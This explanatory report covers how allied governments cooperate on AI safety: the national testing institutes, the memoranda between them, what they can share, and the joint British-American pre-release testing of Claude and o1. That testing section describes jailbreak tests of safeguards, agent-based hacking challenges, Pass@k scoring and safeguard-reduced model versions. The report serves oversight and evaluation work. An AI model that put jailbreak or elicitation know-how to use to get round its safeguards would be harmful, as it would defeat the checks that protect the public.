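# How allied governments cooperate on AI safety, model testing and cyber norms

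## What the agreements cover and which bodies carry them

Allied governments sign agreements on AI safety, test AI models together and promote shared rules for how states behave in cyberspace. The AI work began in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to study the most advanced models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help. Little of this cooperation is legally binding, and most of the institutes see a model before its release only if the developer agrees.

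"Allied" includes treaty allies and close security partners. Treaty allies, which have promised to help defend one another, are the members of NATO, and Japan, South Korea and Australia through their treaties with the United States. Singapore has no such treaty with the United States, but it lets American ships and aircraft use its bases and counts as a close security partner. The European Union is not a state, though most of its members belong to NATO. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand also form the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership dating from the 1940s. These older ties matter for AI because test results can be dangerous. A full account of how a model helped someone make a pathogen would help others make it too, and allies already have channels for sharing secrets.

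### Frameworks, tests, norms and trades

A safety framework is a text in which governments agree which risks from AI matter and what they or the developers should do about them. In the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, for example, the leaders of ten countries and the EU backed cooperation between their new institutes. Evaluation practice is the technical work of building tests, running them and comparing results. In 2025 the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) looked for security weaknesses in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies then described the fixes they had made, as NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) records. (NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's measurement agency and CAISI's home.)

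A cyber norm is a shared expectation, usually non-binding, of how states should behave in cyberspace. In 2015, UN members endorsed a norm that a state should not knowingly damage another's critical infrastructure by cyber means. Norms now overlap with the AI work because models can find and exploit software flaws. States can still cite a norm against each other after years of breaking it, whereas joint testing stops as soon as a developer or its government withholds a model.

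In trade and investment agreements, by contrast, each side exchanges something specific, such as investment, market access, chips or tariff relief. In May 2025 the United States agreed to cut its tariff on a quota of British cars, and Britain agreed to let in more American beef and ethanol. Each government could check whether the other had kept its side of the deal and withhold its own concession if not. An institute that shares a testing method gets nothing so specific in return. Some agreements include both kinds of exchange, notably the Technology Prosperity Deals that the United States signed with Britain, Japan and South Korea in autumn 2025.

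### Evaluations, and why governments want them early

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. To measure capability, testers might have a model attack a practice computer network and record how far it gets. They might also give novices a laboratory task, let half of them use the model, and compare the two groups. Researchers call the difference "uplift". NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) provides draft guidance on the subject; "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that American agencies must now use for AI. To test safeguards, testers try to trick the model into helping with things it should refuse.

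According to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got around its safeguards. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Specialists from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings, where evaluators can use knowledge that no company has about weapons or intrusions.

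Testing a model before release is useful mainly because people can still act on the results. A developer can delay a launch or strengthen a safeguard, and a government can warn hospitals and banks. They have fewer options after release, especially with open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and copy. Governments also have reason not to leave testing to the companies. In *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the Society for Computers & Law summarises what British MPs heard in 2026: developers said they would not release unsafe models, but they apply different thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

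Early testing does not settle whether a model is safe. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely AI agents act in the real world, even for something as simple as booking a flight. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) explains that a tester who checks only whether the agent booked the right flight can miss a serious mistake it made on the way.

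### Memoranda

Most agreements between the institutes are memoranda of understanding, which are signed texts that state what governments intend to do. Drafters normally word them to avoid creating obligations under international law. British officials, for instance, write "will" and "participants" instead of the treaty terms "shall" and "parties", so that nobody can later argue that the signatories meant to bind themselves.

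The practical advantage of a memorandum over a treaty is speed. An American treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, and a British government must normally lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it. A minister can sign a memorandum without either step. The one on AI testing that Britain and the United States signed in April 2024 took effect immediately, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety*. But a later minister can drop a memorandum just as easily, and the other government cannot take the matter to court.

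Memoranda are normally non-binding, but a document's title does not determine its legal status. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between Qatar and Bahrain were a binding agreement. US government lawyers also judge a memorandum by its wording rather than its label, and treat some as binding.

### The institutes

The table gives the parent ministry at founding unless a later change is noted.

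| Body | Founded | Parent ministry | Power to demand a model | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | November 2023 | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology; Cabinet Office since July 2026 | None | AI Safety Institute until February 2025, then AI Security Institute |
| CAISI (United States) | November 2023 | Department of Commerce, through NIST | None | US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, then CAISI; CAISSI since autumn 2026 |
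| Japan | February 2024 | Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, through its Information-technology Promotion Agency | None | AI Safety Institute |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Ministry of Science and ICT, through a state research institute | None of its own; the ministry can investigate companies under the AI Basic Act | AI Safety Institute |
| Singapore | May 2024 | Ministry of Communications and Information, since renamed | None | Digital Trust Centre, a university centre that took on the role of AI Safety Institute |
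| Canada | November 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | None | Canadian AI Safety Institute (confusingly, also CAISI) |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | None | AI Safety Institute |
| EU AI Office | January 2024 | European Commission | Can request access, with fines for refusal | European AI Office |

These bodies differ greatly in size. The AI Security Institute says it has over 100 technical staff, and in October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. CAISI gets $10 million a year, which the Associated Press estimates is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The United States therefore has a much smaller testing operation than Britain, even though most allied frontier developers have their headquarters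 there, and the British institute depends on foreign companies for most of what it tests.

### Cyber agencies and foreign ministries

National cyber agencies are older than the AI institutes and have more practice at working together. Britain's is the National Cyber Security Centre. The two relevant US agencies are the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which is part of the Department of Homeland Security and protects civilian networks, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence service in the Department of War. Their counterparts include the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, the Australian Signals Directorate, Japan's National Cybersecurity Office and Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. Several of these agencies, including the British, Canadian and Australian ones, sit inside intelligence services, which makes secret findings easier to share but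 harder for outsiders to check. When the agencies publish jointly, they usually issue security guidance or a public warning.

Foreign ministries run cyber diplomacy. Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, the US State Department and their equivalents elsewhere negotiate norms at the United Nations and agree with allies on when to publicly blame another state for an attack. Model testing is the job of the AI institutes, which do not negotiate norms, so an institute that discovers a new hacking ability in a model has to pass the finding through at least one other agency before it can affect what diplomats do.

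### Who can compel a company

Of the bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office can compel a developer to give it access to a model. Under the EU's AI Act, it can request documents and, if those are insufficient, request access to the model, including its source code, to evaluate it. If a company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act schedules these powers to apply from 2 August 2026. They cover models placed on the EU market, so they are better suited to checking released models than to examining models before release.

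Everyone else depends on companies' consent. In *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded that UK AISI is not a regulator and that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, disclosure of incidents, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee called for a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, with powers to demand independent checks and to delay or prohibit deployment. One argument for keeping the two separate is that companies may show more to a tester that cannot punish them.

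A British law would also have limits. The committee noted that most of the leading models are built by American and Chinese firms, outside Britain's jurisdiction. Parliament could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would find it harder to make a company in San Francisco hand one over before launch, especially if the US government objected, as it did for 17 days in autumn 2026.

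The United States has the jurisdiction but has chosen not to use it this way. President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety test results, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Trump's June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, instructed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

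The same order has the director of the NSA, not CAISI, decide which models qualify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director both sets the classified standard and rules on which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch errors. Allied institutes whose agreements are with CAISI now also have to take an intelligence agency into account.

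### What London and Washington said they were changing

Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025, dropping the word "safety". Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced the British change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, working with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start.

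A letter to Parliament ten days later supports the claim of continuity, at least on the gravest risks. In it, Kyle (2025) told MPs that other programmes in the department now handled bias. He also discussed the possibility that the models themselves might be dangerous, not only the people misusing them. That concern had been central to the Bletchley summit, and a narrow reading of "security" would have excluded it.

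Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June in much more combative terms. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he presented the reform as "pro-innovation" and complained that others had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the job of testing, and the department told it to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations and concentrate on "demonstrable risks", meaning cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The department also told CAISI to assess adversaries' AI systems, including for hidden backdoors.

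So the two institutes ended up with similar views on what to test, which helps joint work, but their governments want different things from them abroad. Kyle spoke of protecting the citizens of Britain and its allies. CAISI's instructions include guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and helping to secure American dominance of international AI standards. Some of those foreign governments are allies whose institutes CAISI works with, probably including the EU because of its AI Act.

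On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and by mid-October the American body, CAISI, had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) judges that the order changes very little in law for now.

Who directs the institutes may matter more than their names. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out how the British government broke up the technology ministry in July 2026 and moved UK AISI to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government. Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* announced on 1 December that Britain would open the institute's expertise to other countries. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information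 that the US administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House.

That move came at a weak moment for the American institute. The Associated Press reported in November that the institute had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had been asking since August why the institute's reports on particular AI systems had ceased. NIST did publish the draft guidance on uplift later that month, with comments open until 22 February. Allies can learn from it how the Americans think a test should work, but it can't replace the results of tests on particular models.

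## What the memoranda between AI institutes commit governments to

Several allied institutes have signed agreements that let them exchange findings privately, test models together and lend each other staff. The agreements contain few specific promises. Even the one between Australia and Canada, which is unusually detailed, sets only two deadlines, one for naming contact officials and one for writing a workplan.

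### The British-American memorandum

Britain and the United States signed their memorandum on 1 April 2024. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), an official summary of its key elements, the two institutes intend to:

- develop a shared approach to evaluating models, including the methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
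- work together on technical research into AI safety
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across all their activities, in accordance with national laws and regulations, "and contracts".

The two governments also said they would seek similar partnerships with other countries and work on international standards for testing. They added a clause on the two institutes to their Technology Prosperity Deal in September 2025.

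The joint test is the only commitment specific enough for an outsider to check, and it has no date. A "shared approach" could mean anything from using the same software to running identical tests and accepting each other's results. The institutes could keep their promise to "explore" staff exchanges by holding one meeting about them.

Official descriptions of the memorandum also differ. Two weeks after the signing, Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, repeated the official summary's five points in a written statement to Parliament, published as the UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* goes further and mentions sharing access to models. Letting a foreign tester use an unreleased model is a much bigger step than telling them how it scored. Donelan's version is probably the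 better guide because it matches the official summary, but the full memorandum may contain more than either description.

### When the model belongs to a company

The words "and contracts" matter because the institutes do not own the models they test. A developer normally hands over an unreleased model under an agreement with one institute, and that agreement can restrict who sees the model and the results. Two governments cannot change the terms of that agreement by signing a memorandum with each other.

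Suppose a company lets the British institute test a new model on condition that the results stay inside the institute. The testers then find a prompt that gets the model to help with making a pathogen. They can tell their American colleagues how they generally look for such prompts, but they need the company's consent to share the prompt itself or the model's scores. Sharing either without consent would break the contract, and the company could stop providing models.

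This is probably why the joint-testing clause specifies a publicly accessible model, which each institute can get without asking the other to breach confidentiality.

The limit matters less when both institutes have their own agreement with the developer. The Korea Times (2026) reported that in June 2026 South Korea became the fourth country whose institute had an agreement with OpenAI, after the United States, Britain and Japan. Each of these institutes can make requests to the company directly. Canada and Australia were not among the four, so they could presumably learn about an unreleased OpenAI model only what OpenAI let one of the others tell them.

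But an agreement with a company need not include access to its models. The Japan AI Safety Institute signed one with Anthropic in October 2025. Its announcement, *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました。* (2025), describes an exchange of information and good practice on how companies can evaluate their models. That exchange could be useful to both sides even if Anthropic shared nothing unreleased.

National law limits sharing too. If American testers use classified knowledge about weapons to judge a model's answers, secrecy rules apply to their findings even when the developer is willing to share them. A result may therefore need permission from both the company and the government before it can be shared abroad. In autumn 2026, when the US government asked developers to withhold new models from British testers, the published terms of the memorandum gave Britain no right to insist on access.

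### Britain's agreements with Canada, Australia and Norway

Britain and Canada announced a partnership in May 2024, six months before Canada had an institute. The UK government's *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership* (2024) offers more practical help than the American memorandum. The two countries said they would make arrangements for secondments, or temporary postings, to each other's institutes. The British institute would share its priority access to the AI Research Resource, a set of publicly funded supercomputers, for joint research with Canada. They also planned research with the American institute on "systemic" safety, which means protecting the parts of society that come to rely on AI. They promised to work toward a memorandum on AI safety but set no date for it.

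They renewed the partnership on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

- On standards, the governments will develop compatible ones, so that each can recognise security practices that the other accepts.
- On information, they will improve their arrangements for sharing, using Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting where appropriate.
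- On technical work, the institutes will hold regular exchanges about frontier models and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and "coordinated evaluation activities".

The Five Eyes clause is the most useful addition because Britain could use those channels to send a Canadian official a finding it would never put in an ordinary email. But secure channels only help with government secrecy. If a developer's contract forbids the British institute from sharing a result, sending it over a classified network would still break the contract.

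The renewal commits the governments to less on staff exchanges than the original did. In 2024 they said they would put measures in place for secondments, but in 2026 they were only "exploring" exchanges. The promise of coordinated evaluations is also loose, since two institutes could meet it by dividing up the work and never examining the same model.

Britain's memorandum with Australia dates from 25 May 2026. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), its aims are to share information on new capabilities and risks, share good practice in testing, do joint research and support the International Network, the group of national AI institutes. The UK government's announcement, *UK and Australia pact on fast moving AI security risks*, adds that the memorandum will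 "open the door" to staff exchanges. Australia was still setting up its institute when the ministers signed, so most of the early benefits were likely to go to Australia.

Norway's agreement is broader and looser. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, signed on 12 November 2026, ministers "committed to explore" six "potential areas" of collaboration, including computing infrastructure and military AI. In another of the six, UK AISI and its named Norwegian counterpart, AI Norway, are to share good practice on security and testing and exchange knowledge about advanced systems. The whole statement is subject to available resources and creates no legal rights or obligations.

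The Norwegian statement brings in both countries' national cyber agencies, so findings about hacking can reach the people who defend networks. It also makes Britain's business and science department responsible for coordinating the work, but that department does not manage UK AISI, which has to carry out the testing clause and now belongs to the Cabinet Office.

Britain has looser ties with France and Germany. In early 2024 its institute formed a partnership with Inria, France's national digital science research institute, according to the UK government's *UK and France to deepen research and AI links following Horizon association*. France had no AI safety institute at the time. Britain and Germany later issued a joint statement on research, testing and standards. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* links the statement to German plans for a national institute.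 Germany formally decided to create one on 8 June 2026, according to the legal research group LawAI.

Demand for these agreements seems to have grown after the British institute evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos and found that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said in April 2026 that many countries wanted to learn from the evaluation. According to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026), Kendall named France, Germany and Canada as partners.

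### Agreements in Asia and the Pacific, and with the EU

Singapore signed two agreements in November 2024. The one with Britain covers research, global norms, information and the joint development of testing frameworks. It also maps out "frameworks around information sharing and intellectual property rights", according to Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *New Singapore-UK Agreement to Strengthen Global AI Safety and Governance* (2024). That suggests the officials anticipated the contract problem but left the solution for later.

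Singapore's agreement with the EU has one of the strongest testing clauses. *Singapore and the European Union Agree to Strengthen Collaboration on AI Safety* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, lists joint assessments of the capabilities, limitations and risks of general-purpose models, and does not limit them to publicly available models. But the ministry's later *Joint Statement of the Second Meeting* says the two sides "reaffirmed the willingness to implement" the agreement. They would probably have mentioned a joint evaluation if they had done one.

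Australia and Canada published the full text of their memorandum in March 2026. The *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) gives the two countries' industry departments 30 days to name the officials in charge and 180 days to write a joint workplan. Possible joint work includes testing tools and methods, technical safeguards, staff exchanges, and research on synthetic content such as deepfakes.

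Much of the rest protects the two governments from each other:

- **Secrets.** The memorandum does not authorise either side to share classified information.
- **Confidentiality.** Each side should treat what it receives as confidential. If it means to disclose something, it will "seek to provide reasonable notice" to the other.
- **Intellectual property.** The departments will deal with any questions in separate contracts, such as non-disclosure or licensing agreements.
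- **Money.** Each side pays its own costs, and neither should expect the other to spend more.
- **Disputes.** The departments will settle disagreements by talking, and will not go to any court or third party.
- **Exit.** Either side can leave with six months' written notice, though nothing legally binds it to wait that long.

The confidentiality clause is weaker than it looks, because a department can pass on its partner's information without permission and only has to try to give notice. A company with valuable secrets would probably want a firmer promise, which is presumably one reason the memorandum allows separate non-disclosure agreements.

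Canada seems to have reused the text of the Australian memorandum in the one its institute signed with South Korea's in July 2026. The list of information to exchange in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and Republic of Korea sign memorandum of understanding* (2026) begins with the same items: technologies, risks, methodologies, tools and evaluations. Synthetic content and measurement science also reappear. Reusing a text makes it easier to build a network, because lawyers on each side have less to argue about. It also means that we can infer little from a long list of topics about what the two institutes actually plan to do.

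Japan, by contrast, has evidently been able to do technical work with allies without a separate memorandum for each. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) highlights the agreement with Anthropic, but describes the institute's dealings with Britain, the United States, Canada, South Korea and others as exchanges of views. Japan still takes part in the International Network's joint tests.

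India's nearest equivalent is an agreement between governments. Australia, Canada and India signed a memorandum on technology and innovation on 10 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Australia, Canada and India signed memorandum of understanding*. It covers AI, semiconductors and cloud computing. *South Korea Partners with 4 Nations, Including UK and Australia* (Hong, 2026) reports that the national standards bodies of South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Australia and Canada signed a separate memorandum in June 2026 on work that precedes formal AI standards.

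The EU AI Office and UK AISI also work together on safety and security, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). The EU body can fine companies, so a developer might reasonably worry that something it voluntarily showed the British testers would end up in an EU enforcement file. In *Looking ahead*, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues (2025) considered four levels of engagement between the two bodies, from full collaboration to deliberate separation.

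### The clauses compared

The rows marked with an asterisk are based on official summaries and announcements, which can leave clauses out, so a dash there may mean only that the source omitted the clause. None of the published terms includes a formal review by the governments, at a set date, of whether the agreement has worked.

| Agreement | Testing | Information | Staff | Standards | Money | Deadlines and exit |
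|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK–US, April 2024* | At least one joint test of a public model | All activities, within laws and contracts | Explore exchanges | Work with other governments on testing standards | — | — |
| UK–Canada, May 2024 | Share expertise | Regular exchanges on standards work | Put measures in place for secondments | Share knowledge and align | No funds, but shared computing | Work toward a memorandum, undated |
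| UK–Singapore, November 2024* | Develop testing frameworks | Exchange knowledge between institutes | — | Work on international standards | — | — |
| EU–Singapore, November 2024* | Joint tests of general-purpose models | Share expertise and good practice | — | Activities on general-purpose AI | — | — |
| Australia–Canada, March 2026 | Joint tools and methods | Exchange, excluding classified material | Facilitate exchanges | Coordinate on guidelines and standards | Each pays its own costs | Contacts in 30 days, workplan in 180; six months' notice to leave |
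| UK–Australia, May 2026* | Share good practice | Capabilities and risks | "Open the door" to exchanges | Develop good practice for testing | — | — |
| Canada–South Korea, July 2026* | Explore joint tools and methods | Technologies, risks and evaluations | — | Support international standards | — | Regular consultations, no dates |
| UK–Canada renewal, October 2026* | Explore coordinated evaluations | Regular exchanges; Five Eyes channels | Explore exchanges | Develop compatible standards | — | — |
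| UK–Norway, November 2026 | Share good practice | Capabilities and risks | — | Work together in international bodies | Subject to available resources | Regular contact, no dates |

How joint work is funded may explain much of the rest of the table. An institute that wants to run a joint test or send someone abroad has to pay for it from a budget that its own government set for other purposes, so work for a foreign partner is easy to cut when money is short.

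### Which promises governments have kept

Britain and the United States carried out the joint test they had promised. By November 2024 their institutes had tested an Anthropic model together and, with Singapore, an openly available model from Meta. Britain has also kept the promise to form similar partnerships, as the table shows.

The clearest result of the British-Canadian partnership is the C$1 million that the Canadian institute gave in July 2025 to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The partnership's text did not mention this payment. The Government of Canada (2025) put the project's total backing at C$29 million, from a coalition that included Amazon Web Services and the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences. The project offers researchers grants, computing time and a route to venture capital. Canada's contribution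 was small, but anyone can check its amount and intended recipient in the Canadian announcement.

Other British-Canadian promises are harder to trace. The October 2026 renewal mentions the 2024 partnership and a wider growth agreement from 2025, but not the promised memorandum on AI safety. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's website lists a memorandum with Australia and none with Britain. This is weak evidence that no British memorandum exists, because the list also omits the South Korean one, which certainly does. The renewal returns to "exploring" staff exchanges, which suggests that the 2024 plan for secondments produced little, though a few people may have moved without an announcement.

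The Australian-Canadian workplan was due by about the start of September 2026, if both sides had signed the memorandum by the day it came out. Neither government has to publish the plan, so outsiders may not know whether they met the deadline.

Information sharing is the hardest promise to check, partly because an institute that announced every warning it received would soon stop receiving them. But governments could publish how many joint evaluations they ran, how many people they exchanged and whether they finished their workplan without revealing any secrets. Parliaments could then at least tell whether a partnership was active.

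### What the institutes can safely share

The statement of intent that accompanied the 2024 Seoul Declaration, published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, included sharing information about models "as appropriate". Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, tries to work out what would be appropriate for the British and American institutes to share with the wider International Network.

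Thurnherr sees three benefits. If institutes agree on methods and standards, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less reason to move to the country with the weakest rules. Openness also builds trust, since other countries may blame Britain and the United States for risks that those two were best placed to see. And institutes with few staff can get more done if they do not repeat one another's work.

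Companies may stop cooperating with an institute that shares their secrets. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. Leaked test methods are a particular problem because criminals could use the special techniques that testers often need to bring out a model's dangerous abilities. Even a test result alone can help an adversary by showing which research is worth pursuing.

Thurnherr also mentions a subtler risk, that institutes relying on the same methods may all miss the same thing. If five of them run the same flawed test and get the same wrong answer, their agreement will make them more confident in it. Some duplication of effort is therefore worthwhile.

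The proposed procedure starts with two questions about any piece of information: could it be proprietary, and could a leak advance AI capabilities or harm national security? If the answer to both is no, the institute should share it by default. If either answer is yes, it should hold the information back from the network for now, though it might still tell a trusted ally. Unclear cases need individual decisions. Applied to the institutes' work, this gives three groups:

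- **Share by default:** standards for evaluation and risk management, testing software, definitions of an AI incident, and lessons about how to run an institute.
- **Decide case by case:** early research findings, forecasts of future capabilities, detailed test methods, and the results of evaluations once the model is on the market.
- **Keep to close allies, if anyone:** results from before a model's release, access to unreleased models, detailed reports of cyber incidents at AI companies, and secrets such as a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned).

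Institutes hardly need memoranda to share testing tools. Britain's institute has published its testing software, Inspect, and Japan's released an evaluation tool with its source code in September 2025. Anyone can download them, including institutes in countries that have signed no memorandum.

Memoranda could make more difference to the second and third groups, but their terms are weakest there. The Australian-Canadian memorandum excludes classified material, and the British-American one is subject to contracts. Only the British-Canadian renewal explicitly names channels built for sensitive reporting. Most members of the network, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore, are outside the Five Eyes.

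Thurnherr's ratings are judgements about broad categories, not based on records of actual leaks or refusals, and the paper recommends splitting the categories further. That seems right, especially for results from before release. A blanket rule against sharing these results would block prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, which are dangerous in the wrong hands. It would also block warnings that are less dangerous and would give an ally time to prepare, such as a warning that a model due next month is much better than its predecessors at finding flaws in a common type of software.

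Institutes could settle some of this with companies in advance. A testing agreement could specify which partner institutes may receive a short warning, what the warning may contain and how quickly the company must object. Companies would probably agree more readily to sharing a one-page summary than full results. They would also need to trust every institute on the list, and including the EU AI Office would be harder to justify because it can fine them.

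Staff exchanges are another way to pass on knowledge, and perhaps a better one for testing methods. Much of the skill in evaluation is hard to write down, such as knowing how long to keep trying before concluding that a model can't do something, or when a high score comes from a broken test. A visitor can learn this by working on evaluations of released models, without seeing anything a company wants to protect. If the visitor works on an unreleased model, the developer may want them to sign its confidentiality terms, which would prevent them from sharing some of what they learned with colleagues at home.

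Differences in size also make staff exchanges harder. Japan's institute reported about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, and put its British counterpart at about 200. Sending two people abroad for a year would take away about a fifteenth of the Japanese institute's staff, but only a hundredth of the British institute's. An equal exchange would suit Britain much better than Japan, so the larger institute may have to pay for visitors or send more people than it receives. None of the published agreements sets a number of posts, a length of stay or a budget.

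## How allied institutes test AI models together

In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then OpenAI's o1, before each was released. In their memorandum, the two governments had promised only one joint test, of a model already open to the public. Each institute ran its own tests on both models rather than a shared one, and the two worked together on the methods and on interpreting the results.

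### Getting access and dividing the work

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. The agreements set up US AISI's access to each company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. US AISI also planned to work closely with its British counterpart, UK AISI, on the safety feedback it would give the companies. UK AISI had begun testing unreleased models by February 2024, according to its *Updates on AISI's work*.

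The companies gave the testers access to their models for a limited period. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) acknowledged in their report on the Claude test that ordinary users, who have much longer, would probably find better ways to use the model and more thorough ways around its safeguards. The testers also worked on versions that could differ from the final product. This mattered for o1, because the early version had trouble calling tools and formatting its answers (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024, second report).

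The institutes tested Claude in four risk areas. They left safeguards out of the o1 tests, and the version of the model they received did not yet have all the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

| Risk area | American tests | British tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,166 multiple-choice questions on practical research | Findings withheld |
| Hacking | 40 public challenges | 47 challenges, 32 of them private |
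| Software and AI development | 9 public tasks in improving a machine-learning model | 14 families of tasks in software, machine learning and general reasoning |
| Safeguards (Claude only) | Public jailbreaks | Public and private jailbreaks |

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. In the published work, the two institutes used the same test material only in their jailbreak tests, which both took requests from HarmBench, a public collection. Using different tasks elsewhere let them test more in a short time, but it also meant that neither institute could check the other's scores by repeating its tests.

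### Choosing tasks and comparison models

Public tasks come with useful data on how people did. Cybench, the American hacking set, uses challenges from four professional-level competitions, and the testers knew how long the fastest human team had taken on each challenge, from two minutes to nearly 25 hours. But a model's training data may include the solutions, so the British institute also had experts write private challenges. Claude did slightly worse on these, which could mean that its training data included some of the public ones, but the two groups of tasks also differed in other ways.

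British reviewers rated each challenge by the skill it required. A "technical non-expert" might be a software engineer who knows little about security, an "apprentice" has one to three years of professional experience in security, and a "practitioner" has three to ten. The scale goes up to a well-resourced nation state, but the institute had no tasks for the two nation-state levels and few for practitioners and experts. The test could therefore show that a model was about as good as a beginner, but it could provide very little evidence about whether a model was dangerous in expert hands.

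The institutes ran the same tasks on models that were already public: the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, and, in the second test, the upgraded Claude. If a new model does no better than one that people have used for months, its release probably adds little risk of the kind being tested. In the first test, the institutes tuned their set-up mostly for the two Claude models so that they would be less likely to miss a real advance by the new one. This made the comparison a little unfair to OpenAI's models.

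### Running the model with tools

For most of the hacking and software tasks, the testers turned the model into an agent, which works in a loop:

1. The testers' software sends the model a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of what it has tried so far.
2. The model replies with a command, usually after some written reasoning.
3. The software runs the command on a virtual computer, adds the result to the record and goes back to the first step.

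The tools included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for hacking, a program that helps work out what compiled software does. In a hacking challenge, the agent had to find a "flag", usually a random string of characters hidden in the target system. The American testers gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and stopped any attempt that reached 100 messages.

They then calculated two scores. Pass@1 is the average success rate over all attempts, and Pass@10 is the share of challenges that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. A challenge solved in only one of ten attempts counts as 0.1 towards Pass@1 and 1 towards Pass@10. When an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt has worked, Pass@10 is the better guide to what they could do, because they can keep trying.

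Before the full run, staff tried the model on a separate set of practice tasks, read the logs and fixed whatever had limited its performance. For o1, they rewrote prompts and added ways to recover from errors. After the first full run, they made more fixes and ran everything again. This took scarce time, but without it the testers might have mistaken a formatting problem for a lack of ability.

The British institute also had people help Claude with challenges it had failed. One challenge required exploiting three weaknesses. Claude consistently found two of them, but even with extra hints it showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, which involved cryptography. This kind of test is closer to real misuse, where a person can correct the model when it gets stuck.

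### What the scores showed

Models have improved greatly since the scores below were recorded. The hacking rows use Pass@10. "Best other" is the highest score among the comparison models.

| Test | Upgraded Claude | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
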